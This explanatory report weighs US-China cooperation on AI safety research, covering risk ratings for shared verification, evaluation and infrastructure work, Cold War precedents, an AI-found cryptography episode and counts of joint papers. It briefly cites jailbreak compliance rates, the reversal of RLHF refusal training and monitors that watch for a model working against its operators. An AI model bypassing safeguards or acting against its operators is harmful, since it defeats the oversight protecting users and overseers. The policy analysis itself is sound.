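# International Cooperation on AI Research and Talent: Prospects and Obstacles

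## What international cooperation on AI research is, and the case for and against it

International cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) research is work on AI that scientists, companies or governments in different countries do jointly or agree to do in parallel. Examples include a paper with authors in Boston and Beijing, or a government laboratory testing a model with a foreign counterpart. Much of the debate about cooperation concerns the United States and China, because they build the most advanced AI systems and are also military and economic rivals. The debate is most active over AI safety research, which is technical work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, failure or loss of human control.

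Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, divide cooperation into coordination and collaboration. Coordination means that parties state shared views or goals and then pursue them separately. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union did this when they signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, which affirmed a common intent to steer AI toward beneficial uses but set up no joint work. Collaboration means that parties carry out a piece of work together, as the American and British AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) did when they ran a joint testing exercise. Both countries also signed the Seoul statement, so they cooperate in both ways. The distinction matters because a rival may learn a good deal from a joint test but very little from a joint statement.

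Cooperation also happens at different levels. Researchers write papers together, often because one has expertise that the other lacks. Scientists who train in one country and take a post in another bring methods and contacts with them. Specialists meet at conferences to compare results and sometimes to agree on priorities. In May 2026, for example, more than 100 participants from 13 countries met in Singapore and produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Joint institutions pool money and staff from several states in one project. Governments negotiate agreements, exchange information and assign their technical agencies to work on common problems.

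Companies also conduct AI research across borders. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced deep learning worldwide. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese AI company. Supporters of cooperation can reasonably cite the laboratory's research, and opponents can reasonably cite Lee's later role in China's AI industry.

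### The case for cooperation

The most common argument for cooperation is that AI's risks cross borders. The Singapore group, whose steering committee included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from North America and Andrew Yao and Xue Lan from China, reasons that misuse or malfunction in one place can cause harm anywhere. The clearest example is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. After a developer in one country releases such a model, no other country can recall it. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, governments declared many AI risks "inherently international in nature". People in both Beijing and Washington make this argument. Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, maintains that no country can resolve the risks alone, and Center for American Progress' *The U.S.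 and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, from a Washington think tank, urges the two governments to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research.

In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du base the case for cooperation on American national security rather than goodwill. An AI-enabled cyberattack can spread through third countries and shared software, so each country benefits if the other contains one early. They argue that Washington can act on this interest without trusting China, sharing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) or slowing its own AI development.

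Pooling cost and expertise is an older motive for cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues give the examples of the International Space Station and ITER, a fusion experiment that several rival powers fund together. This motive looks weak for building frontier AI because private money is plentiful. The Singapore group expects AI investment in 2026 to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy. The motive is stronger for safety research, where the group says spending still lags behind spending on capabilities. If safety money is short, two countries that unknowingly fund the same experiment waste some of it, so the group wants agreement on research priorities and wide sharing of results. The United States might benefit from Chinese findings. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, points out that Chinese researchers have been inventive with far less computing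 power and could well make the next advance in testing.

Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, puts more emphasis on seeing what the other side is doing. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's safety testing will assume there is none and feel pressure to cut their own. The Open Skies Treaty is a military precedent, under which countries let others fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. Each government saw enough to be less afraid of surprise, while the sensor limit restricted what it could learn.

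Supporters of cooperation disagree about whether trust must come before joint research or can result from it. *Finding Safe Zones for Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, treats trust as a result. Its examples are scientists who had worked together across the Iron Curtain and later helped their countries through difficult issues, and scientists with similar histories who helped the United States and Iran reach a nuclear deal. History also offers evidence that trust has to come first. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, which were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Sharing more complex nuclear safety technology took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information,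 according to a 2024 study by Ding summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). AI safety methods range from the simple to the very complex, so both accounts may be right about different parts of the field. Sheehan avoids the problem by asking only for confidence that the other side understands a risk, which an expert can often judge from a serious conversation.

### The case against

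Opponents worry most about helping a rival catch up. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is the fullest recent statement of this worry, and it comes from an AI company. It argues that the states that build the most capable AI will set the rules for it, and that the Chinese Communist Party would use a lead to automate repression and strengthen its army. The army already buys commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. AI is dual-use, meaning it can serve civilian purposes as well as military or harmful ones, and Anthropic expects that a government will be able to field a new military capability within weeks of a model acquiring it.

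Supporters of cooperation most need to answer Anthropic's further argument that a close race is itself bad for safety. It argues that companies with a competitor close behind release models sooner and test them less, and that governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would allow time for caution and give the US government more influence over safety in China. On this view, any help that narrows the lead would make both countries less safe, whatever its immediate benefit.

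Anthropic supports this with figures on Chinese practice. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has a commercial stake in the conclusion, though the 94% figure comes from a government body. The figures also support the case for cooperation, because if Chinese models have weak safeguards and circulate worldwide, the rest of the world has more reason to want Chinese developers to learn better ones. Anthropic itself supports talks with Chinese experts on safety, and most of what it wants to deny China is advanced chips and the chance to copy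 American models.

According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), President Trump repeatedly declared in September 2026 that the nation that leads on AI "wins" and warned that regulating the technology would help China. That month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the United States to slow China's progress but also said that a slower global pace would require China's cooperation. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

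Joint projects can also leak information, because a partner may learn things that nobody meant to share. Another risk is free-riding, in which one party benefits from work that others pay for. Zhang and Du describe how free-riding discourages openness about accidents. A laboratory that reports a failure makes everyone safer, but it bears the burden alone and may reveal weaknesses to attackers. Unless a rule requires all parties to report, each does best by reading the others' reports and publishing none of its own.

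Joint bodies can also be slow. ITER is nine years behind schedule, and Bucknall and colleagues note that private fusion companies are on track to overtake it. The Singapore group estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months. At that pace, a nine-year delay would leave a joint AI laboratory studying obsolete systems. ITER is an extreme example because it requires building an enormous machine. A shared research programme that rents computing power need not take as long, but several governments would still have to agree on its budget, its staff and what to keep secret.

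### Absolute and relative gains

Much of this dispute depends on whether states judge a deal by absolute or relative gains. A state concerned with absolute gains considers whether the deal would leave it better off, while one concerned with relative gains may turn down a deal that would benefit it because its rival would benefit more.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the second attitude into a formula. A state's security equals its own capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient", written ψ. If ψ is zero, the state ignores its rival. The higher ψ is, the more each step forward by the rival hurts. The formula has no term for safety, so for the example here it needs one:

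value of a project = safety benefit + own capability gain − ψ × rival's capability gain

In a hypothetical example, a leading state has 10 points of AI capability, a follower has 7, and they are considering two joint safety projects. Project A is a shared test for dangerous behaviour, which teaches the follower a little about building models. Project B is a shared training method that makes models more obedient and much more capable. Because the follower has more to learn, it gains more from Project B than the leader does.

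| Invented example | Project A: shared test | Project B: shared training method |
|---|---|---|
| Safety benefit to each state | 5 | 5 |
| Leader's capability gain | 0 | 1 |
| Follower's capability gain | 1 | 4 |
| Leader's advantage afterwards (3 before) | 2 | 0 |
| Value to leader if ψ = 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Value to leader if ψ = 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Value to follower if ψ = 2 | 6 | 7 |

A leader that counts only absolute gains accepts both projects and slightly prefers B. With ψ at 2, it still accepts A, because the 5 points of safety outweigh the 2 it subtracts for the follower's progress. It refuses B, which would eliminate its lead, even though B makes both countries safer and more capable. The follower wants both projects. The leader refuses B once ψ passes 1.5 but refuses A only once ψ passes 5, so it can accept a project with a small capability side effect even when rivalry is strong.

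*Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, and both cut safety to the minimum. It reaches this result roughly by leaving safety out of each state's calculation, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and loss of control over AI a prospective one. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) disputes this for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It argues that a system powerful enough to decide a military contest is also the kind most likely to escape control or provoke a war, so a state that cares about its own survival should prefer that both hold back. It calls this a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other does and to race if the other races. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also finds that the overall incentives favour cooperation. Reliable information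 about the rival can be enough to change a government's choice in a trust dilemma, but not by itself in a prisoner's dilemma. Which model fits depends on how much the leaders of the day fear an accident, which can't be calculated.

Political scientists had a version of this argument decades ago. *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, a project summary in the EU's CORDIS database, credits Grieco with bringing relative gains (how much a state gains compared with its partner) into the game theory of cooperation in 1988. Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* that concern about relative gains blocks cooperation mainly between two states, and matters much less when there are more competitors. A state with several rivals that rejects every deal in which its partner gains more will fall behind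 the states that accept such deals. Snidal's point is more encouraging for cooperation among middle powers than for frontier AI, where two countries lead.

One way around the problem is a deal that keeps the gap between the two countries as it is. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which both countries stop capability research and continue safety research. In the model, the probability of global catastrophe is 80% in a full-speed race, 27% with a 12-month mutual pause, and 7% with a 24-month pause. The 7% figure assumes that the first country's arrival at very advanced AI ends the dangerous period for both. If the follower still has to go through its own dangerous period, the probability with a 24-month pause is 79%. Keeping the gap is also politically difficult. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently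 in second place, and those are the terms most likely to reassure Washington.

### Why safety research is a special case

Safety research differs from most strategic technology in that a state can benefit when its rival has the results. An American who fears an accident in a Chinese laboratory is better off if that laboratory has good tests. The Singapore group compares this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for every order but share information on aviation safety because a crash frightens passengers away from both. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Project A is a technique of this kind. Project B also has real counterparts, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it on the ratings.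 Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a safety technique that also improved performance.

Sheehan concedes that it can be hard to separate research on how to test for a dangerous ability from research on how to build it. Bucknall and colleagues list four risks to check in each area of research: capability gains for everyone, extra gains for the rival, leaks, and openings for sabotage. Brookings, a Washington think tank, would start with tools for a short list of narrowly defined technical risks and keep any talks on export controls separate.

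The other difficulty is access to frontier models, which a few companies own. Finished results are easy to share, and Amodei has long argued that safety methods spread to other companies once published, but producing them often requires studying these models closely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to AI companies, because they need to examine the training process as well as the finished model. He reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

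Foreign researchers are much further from that kind of access. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict the use of their models in China. Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026, and later suspended two newer models entirely for several weeks to comply with American export controls, as Fortune (2026) reported. Researchers outside these companies can freely study open-weight models, which are useful for many questions but are some months behind the frontier and lack any new behaviour that has appeared there. A government that promises to share safety research can therefore deliver only what its own institutes and universities produce, unless the companies agree to share their work or a law compels them to.

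## Which AI safety research rival states could share

A government could share some safety research with a rival at little risk, but other safety research would help the rival build better models or weapons. Existing checks on international research do little to distinguish the two. Academics typically have to check a foreign partner's name against sanctions lists and look for military links, and companies in the United States must report certain foreign investments to a government committee. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these checks consider the particular technology, which their 2025 assessment tries to do for AI safety. Its 22 authors work at universities and policy institutes in Britain, the United States, Canada and France, and none is at a Chinese institution.

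### The four risks

Joint safety research can make AI systems more capable everywhere, either because safety and capability improve together or because a safety method allows the release of a model that was previously too hard to control. A state may dislike even an equal gain for every country, because it wanted the capability for itself alone. If the capability is dangerous enough, the danger may be a reason not to do the research at all, even at home.

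A rival may also gain more than its partner, either by making better use of the results or by benefiting from the knowledge and computing power the partner brings. This can happen even when the research does not advance the frontier, since a country that is behind can catch up by learning what the leader already knows.

Bucknall and colleagues use "exposing sensitive information" mainly to mean revealing information about strategic technology other than AI. For example, two countries might want to estimate how much damage an AI-run cyberattack could do to a power grid. A useful estimate depends on where the grid's control systems are weak, which neither country would tell the other.

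Working together also gives a partner access that it can abuse. It might hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides write, or use shared computers for its own project.

### How four areas of research compare

Bucknall and colleagues assess these risks in four areas where cooperation had begun or had prominent supporters. Verification mechanisms are technical ways to check claims about an AI system or its hardware. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. Infrastructure means the computers and software that safety researchers use, and evaluations measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

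| Area | More capability worldwide | More capability for the rival | Sensitive information exposed | Chance for a partner to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

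Protocols get the lowest ratings because they record what all the parties already know. Negotiators can leave out any topic that touches national security, and nobody needs access to a model. For example, today's databases of AI incidents rely on news articles. If governments agreed on what counts as an "AI incident", they could compare their own records, and each would still decide which details to hand over. They could also agree on how developers should protect a model's weights (its trained parameters) without describing any developer's actual defences. Countries already do this in cryptography, agreeing on international standards while keeping their own implementations private.

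The problem with protocols is political. To prevent favouritism, World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese actors have pushed standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and then used those rules to justify enforcing the standards on foreign companies in China. The researchers add that such misuse is the exception.

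Verification research is almost as suitable for sharing because the parties can choose in advance which claim to check. Checking a developer's statement that it trained a model on a particular dataset produces only a yes or a no, whereas an open-ended search into its training data could reveal far more. The remaining risks come from building and using the verification mechanism. Engineers designing a device to go inside AI chips may need detailed knowledge of those chips, and an inspector counting chips in a data centre may also see its security measures. A partner could also plant a flaw in the mechanism that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also point to proposed devices that would not require knowledge of the chip's design.

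Infrastructure is riskier because it has so many uses. A computing cluster for safety experiments can also train other models, and connecting it to national facilities may require revealing how those facilities work. The capability ratings are still fairly low because plenty of AI infrastructure already exists and partners who share a machine are more likely to notice what the others are doing with it. Some infrastructure carries little risk of exposing secrets, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, which are both software for running evaluations.

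Evaluations pose a different problem because techniques for finding the most a model can do often also improve its performance. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. Evaluators use the instruction to avoid underestimating a model, and some developers have built it into their products.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude from these ratings that verification and protocols are easier for rivals to share than infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise against trying the latter two. The differences are small: no rating is higher than "moderate", and evaluations are only half a step worse than verification on three risks and the same on the fourth. The ratings are also their judgements about typical projects, not measurements, so a joint test for biased answers could well be safer than a joint project to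 redesign chips.

More importantly, Bucknall and colleagues assess only the risks of cooperating in each area. They leave the benefits to later research and do not claim to have found the best areas for cooperation. This omission matters most for protocols. A protocol that records what everyone already knows is safe to negotiate but may teach nobody anything. Its value depends on whether governments and companies follow it. A joint evaluation is riskier, but it could be worth much more if it uncovered a dangerous flaw.

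### Proving how much computing power a training run used

Suppose, as an invented example, that two countries agree to tell each other about any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ calculations. A company in one of them reports that its latest run used 10,000 chips for 52 days, which is about 4.5 million seconds, and that each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ calculations a second. The most that the run can have used is:

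10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ calculations per second × 4.5 million seconds = 4.5 × 10²⁵ calculations

That is less than half the limit. To accept the claim, an inspector has to confirm the number of chips, their top speed and the dates. The inspector does not need to know the model's size, its training data or how efficiently the company used its chips, because the total is calculated as if every chip ran at full speed throughout.

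Nothing in this calculation helps anyone build a better model, so both capability risks are close to zero. The visit could still reveal the data centre's security arrangements, and a rigged meter could report fewer chips than the company used. The hardest problem is chips that the inspector does not know about, since the company could have done half of the training somewhere else. Bucknall and colleagues propose spot checks of chip shipments as a backup and say that hardware verification is still at an early stage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists roughly 400 research questions. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI development. Their questions include which computing power governments would need to monitor during a halt, and how they could monitor even the part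 they know about.

This is a good subject for joint research because much of it is unfinished. Each government would also find it easier to trust an instrument that its own engineers had helped design.

### Testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon

A test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons is harder to share at every stage. Specialists have to write questions and correct answers about the steps where an amateur would probably fail. Testers then have to get the model to perform as well as it can, because a weak attempt would make a dangerous model look safe. Anyone who received the whole test would have a guide to the hardest parts of the work and to the best way of getting a model to help with them. A government that wanted a model with these abilities could also use the score to measure its progress. A partner that runs the test itself also needs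 access to the model, although Bucknall and colleagues think it unlikely that a partner could use this access to do harm undetected.

Rival states could agree on which dangers to test AI models for and which results should stop a release, while keeping their own test questions private. Early trials suggest that testers can run an evaluation in a sealed computing environment that keeps the test data private. Britain and the United States, which are allies, have gone further and tested models jointly.

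### Why some safety methods also improve capability

A capability externality is a gain in AI capabilities that is a side effect of safety research. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the gain comes from training a model to give answers people prefer. A newly trained language model only continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Developers then ask people to compare several of its answers and train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They use those predictions as a score and adjust the first model until its answers score well.

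If raters mark down instructions for making a poison, the model learns to refuse such requests. But raters also prefer answers that are correct, clear and relevant, so the same training makes the model better at following instructions of every kind. A developer who explains how to train a model to refuse therefore also explains how to make it more helpful. A rival can also reverse the refusal training by rewarding answers to requests that the original developer wanted the model to refuse.

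RLHF's safety gain is also less dependable than its capability gain, since users can still use prompts to get past the safeguards of models trained with it. RLHF has been public for years, so it is too late to keep it secret, but deciding whether to share the next method of this kind will be difficult. Sheehan's rule of thumb accepts a small gain in capability for a large gain in safety, and it is hard to apply because researchers seldom know the size of either gain when a joint project begins.

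### What the Cold War precedents show

Supporters of sharing often cite three cases in which the United States and the Soviet Union, or later Russia, exchanged sensitive technology or information. In the simplest case, the United States shared Permissive Action Links, which are locks for nuclear warheads. Their early designs revealed no weapons secrets. The United States wanted Soviet warheads to have locks because an accidental explosion could have led to war, and a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

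AI safeguards are often harder to separate from the technology they control than the locks on nuclear weapons are. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make a model useful as well as safe, so they can't describe this safeguard without revealing part of how they build the product. Tools outside the model are easier to separate, such as a program that watches for signs of a cyberattack or of a model working against its operators. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could compare how well such monitoring systems work with less risk than testing models together.

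In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American scientists measured the yield of a nuclear explosion at a Soviet test site, and Soviet scientists did the same in Nevada. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to verify compliance. They compared measurements while keeping the designs of the devices secret. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements.

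Checking the size of an underground nuclear test resembles the training example above, because both involve comparing one number with a limit. But instruments in other countries can detect the shock waves from an underground explosion, and a training run produces no such signal. Governments would also have to keep lowering a limit on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. An explosion of 150 kilotons, by contrast, is as powerful today as it was in 1974.

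Under the Open Skies Treaty, the observed country could inspect the aircraft before take-off to confirm that it carried only the agreed sensors, or supply its own aircraft instead. These rules are a useful model for AI inspections, where the host could supply the measuring equipment and the visitor could examine it first. But an aerial photograph of a data centre shows only the building and its cooling equipment, not what the chips are doing. An inspector has to go inside, and it is harder to limit what a person sees there than to limit a camera's resolution. The treaty's careful design also did not stop the United States from leaving in 2020 and Russia in 2021, when relations worsened.

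In all three cases governments controlled the technology and could order their own laboratories to take part. Most frontier models belong to companies.

### What both countries already worry about

A project can be safe to share and still fail because one side has no interest in it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for shared interests in documents written for domestic audiences. In April 2024 they gathered 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards and companies' papers about their models, but excluded international declarations. Researchers read the texts in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed. Two authors then separately rated the overlap between the countries' views as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their disagreements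 by discussion.

The strong overlaps are mostly about ordinary product quality. Both countries worry about unreliable AI systems and about users being unable to find out how a system reaches its decisions. Both also want to use AI to improve safety and to consult experts, companies and other groups. The overlap is moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It is weak on privacy, legal liability, and restrictions on data and computing power.

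The word "moderate" can hide a large difference. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI framed the risk of biological and chemical weapons in terms of how much a model adds to what someone could already find on the internet. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked institute, tested models for hazardous chemicals as a form of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. In 2024 a Chinese safety standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft removed the passage. If two countries test for such different things, they could exchange all their results and still learn little about each other's models.

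Siddiqui and colleagues agree with Bucknall and colleagues about technical standards. Siddiqui's team recommends talks on reliability, robustness and adversarial testing, limited to the safety of commercial products. It also recommends including Chinese companies in the industry's work on labelling AI-generated content, which Bucknall and colleagues count as verification. Saad Siddiqui is a lead author of both studies, so their agreement is not fully independent.

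Siddiqui and colleagues want the two governments to discuss evaluations for national security, while Bucknall and colleagues rate joint work on them as relatively risky. These positions are compatible if officials discuss which abilities to test for and what results would be unacceptable, but do not share the tests themselves. Officials might build on the unofficial International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from both countries have proposed such limits.

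The weak overlap on computing power is a bigger problem for verification. Proving how much computing power a company used helps little unless governments have agreed on a limit or a reporting rule. In 2024 there was some basis for a shared rule. Biden's order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, and Chinese legal scholars had proposed registration rules that could depend on a model's capability or computing power. President Trump has since rescinded the order, which weakens the whole comparison because 161 of the 189 American passages come from the executive branch, many of them from that order. Siddiqui and colleagues expect American interest in setting global standards to outlast the change of government, so their advice on standards is probably less outdated than the rest.

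### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A recent case in cryptography concerned finished results. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and two other American offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The NSA did not specify which systems (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

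The discoveries came from the tests of cryptographic ability that both companies run before releasing their models. Bucknall and colleagues were concerned mainly about secrets that testers put into an evaluation, but here the evaluation itself produced a secret, which the testers could not have assessed beforehand.

The companies did urge everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of public standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The standards rest on different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. Foreign governments and companies can follow this advice without seeing the attack, but they cannot check it and may not know which of their systems to replace first.

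Days earlier, Anthropic had openly published other AI-found results, which described an attack on a family of methods called lattice cryptography. The attack would need quantum computers of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use today, according to *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). Anthropic therefore published an attack that nobody can yet carry out and withheld weaknesses in systems that people rely on.

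Accounts differ on whether the government also tried to stop the research. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause it, and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had complied. According to Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, wrote on 8 December that the NSA had then disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

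Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT and winner of the Turing Award, accepts caution about publishing a discovery when defenders need time to repair systems in use, but considers it a mistake to slow the research that leads to discoveries. Goldwasser argues that people have reason to trust a cryptographic system only after many experts have tried to break it, and that no one can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a stake in the field's reputation. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Soghoian (2026) also calls it unwise and futile to tell AI companies to stop, and wants the government to brief cryptographers and allow them to speak publicly.

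The companies' own account supports the doubt about containment, since two competitors made such discoveries separately within months. Secrecy can still be worthwhile if it lasts until the repair is finished. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will probably take longer. The Singapore group estimates that open-weight models follow the frontier closely enough to leave defenders little time. Pausing research would not give defenders more time if laboratories elsewhere carried on, and the people most likely to report the next weakness would take longer to find it.

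The NSA was considering further restrictions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. These were security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses with AI. American security clearances normally require citizenship, so requiring them would exclude many foreign researchers already working in the United States and any partners abroad.

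## Joint papers by American and Chinese scientists

American and Chinese scientists arrange most of their joint research themselves, without negotiation between their governments. From about 2005 to 2017, this was the fastest-growing research partnership between any two countries. Simon and Wagner (2025), in *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, report that joint papers across all sciences peaked at about 55,000 in 2017. By 2022 the number had fallen by nearly 20 percent, to about 45,000, and a second database shows a similar fall between 2017 and 2024.

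American scientists kept working with foreign partners outside China. Between 2017 and 2024, their joint papers with colleagues in the European Union rose by 21 percent, and those with colleagues in India nearly doubled.

The fall looks steeper relative to China's total output, because that output was growing so quickly. *Discovery* (2026), from the US government's science statistics agency (NCSES), puts China's output at about 463,000 papers in 2017 and 892,000 in 2022, while the American total barely changed. Over those years, joint papers fell from about 12 to 5 for every 100 Chinese papers, and from 13 to 10 for every 100 American papers. These ratios are rough, since NCSES divides each joint paper between the countries involved, while the count of joint papers includes each one in full.

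Semiconductor research has a similar imbalance. NCSES's *International Collaboration in Semiconductor Research* (2026) counts nearly 27,000 joint American and Chinese papers from 2002 to 2024. The next two pairs of countries had about 10,000 each. In 2024, 53 percent of American semiconductor papers had a foreign co-author, compared with 17 percent of Chinese ones.

### AI and AI safety

It is less clear that joint work on AI has fallen. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reports that researchers in the two countries wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in the decade to early 2025, more than any other pair of countries. The figure comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which also found that joint papers in all fields fell by 5 percent in 2021, but that AI was an exception. Stanford University, however, counted about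 9,660 joint AI papers in 2021, down from more than 10,000 in 2020, according to eMarketer's *Collaborations falter as US, China compete for AI dominance*. The two universities probably define AI differently.

The newest count is *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* by Will Knight of WIRED, which covers only that conference, one of the leading ones in AI. Knight used OpenAI's coding software to go through the papers and found 141 by American and Chinese laboratories together, or 2.7 percent. In 2024 there were 134 among 4,497, or 3.0 percent. A one-year change this small could easily be chance.

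Simon and Wagner report a much gloomier figure, a 54 percent fall over ten years in joint papers on "advanced neural network applications". They read this as a retreat from militarily sensitive work, but researchers also change topics for scientific reasons. Joint papers on "topic modeling", a technique for sorting documents by theme, fell by 51 percent, and language models have taken over much of that work everywhere. Joint papers on a method of water treatment fell by 46 percent, which is hard to explain by military concerns. A fairer test would compare each fall with the change in all American papers on the same topic.

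Bucknall and colleagues found that in AI safety, China passed the United Kingdom in 2017 as American authors' main foreign partner and still held that position in 2022, the last year with complete data. However, most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, so China's lead covers only a small part of the field.

China also produces a smaller share of safety research than of AI research generally. In Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, 12 percent of safety articles have Chinese authors. Among the most-cited tenth of articles, 20 percent have Chinese authors and 58 percent have American ones. The Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* ranks Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the largest producers of safety research. Tsinghua University, in fifth place, is the only one of the top ten outside the United States. An American safety researcher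 who never works with anyone in China therefore misses a modest share of the papers, but a larger share of the most-cited ones.

### How the counts are made

If three authors at Stanford and one at Tsinghua write a paper, whole counting records it as one joint paper and gives each country full credit. Fractional counting, which NCSES uses for its national totals, gives the United States 0.75 of a paper and China 0.25. The political argument is about who had the idea and who learned more from the other, which neither method measures.

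Both methods go by the authors' institutional addresses, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American. If a professor with posts in Boston and Beijing lists both addresses, a paper that professor writes alone counts as joint. If political pressure leads the professor to drop the Beijing address, the count of joint papers falls even though no collaboration has ended. This may account for some of the decline since 2017.

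Language also affects which papers are counted. NCSES's *Technical Appendix* (2026) explains that the agency relies on Scopus, a commercial database of papers with English titles and abstracts. Simon and Wagner report that Chinese scientists are publishing more in Chinese journals, most of which are in Chinese. Few of those papers are likely to have American co-authors, so any omissions affect China's measured share of world science more than the number of joint papers. The number of papers is also misleading because companies known as paper mills sell authorship of fraudulent articles.

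For AI, the largest gap in counts of papers is unpublished company research. American businesses spent $65 billion on AI research and development in 2023, and much of what they learned never appeared in a journal. The counts therefore cover universities better than they cover the companies at the frontier. They also lag behind events, since a paper can appear years after two scientists agree to work together. Simon and Wagner expect a further decline because political pressure has grown since the papers in their data were written.

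### Microsoft Research Asia

An address count can also miss deep cooperation inside a company. When everyone who wrote a paper works at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, the paper counts as purely Chinese, even though an American company paid for it. The laboratory's 2015 paper on residual networks solved a problem that had held back the field. A neural network processes data in layers, and researchers expected more layers to give better results. But past a certain depth the results got worse, even on the images the network had trained on, so the problem was in the training itself.

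Kaiming He's team added a shortcut around each small group of layers. If *x* is the data going into the group and *F(x)* is what the layers compute from it, the group passes on:

output = *x* + *F(x)*

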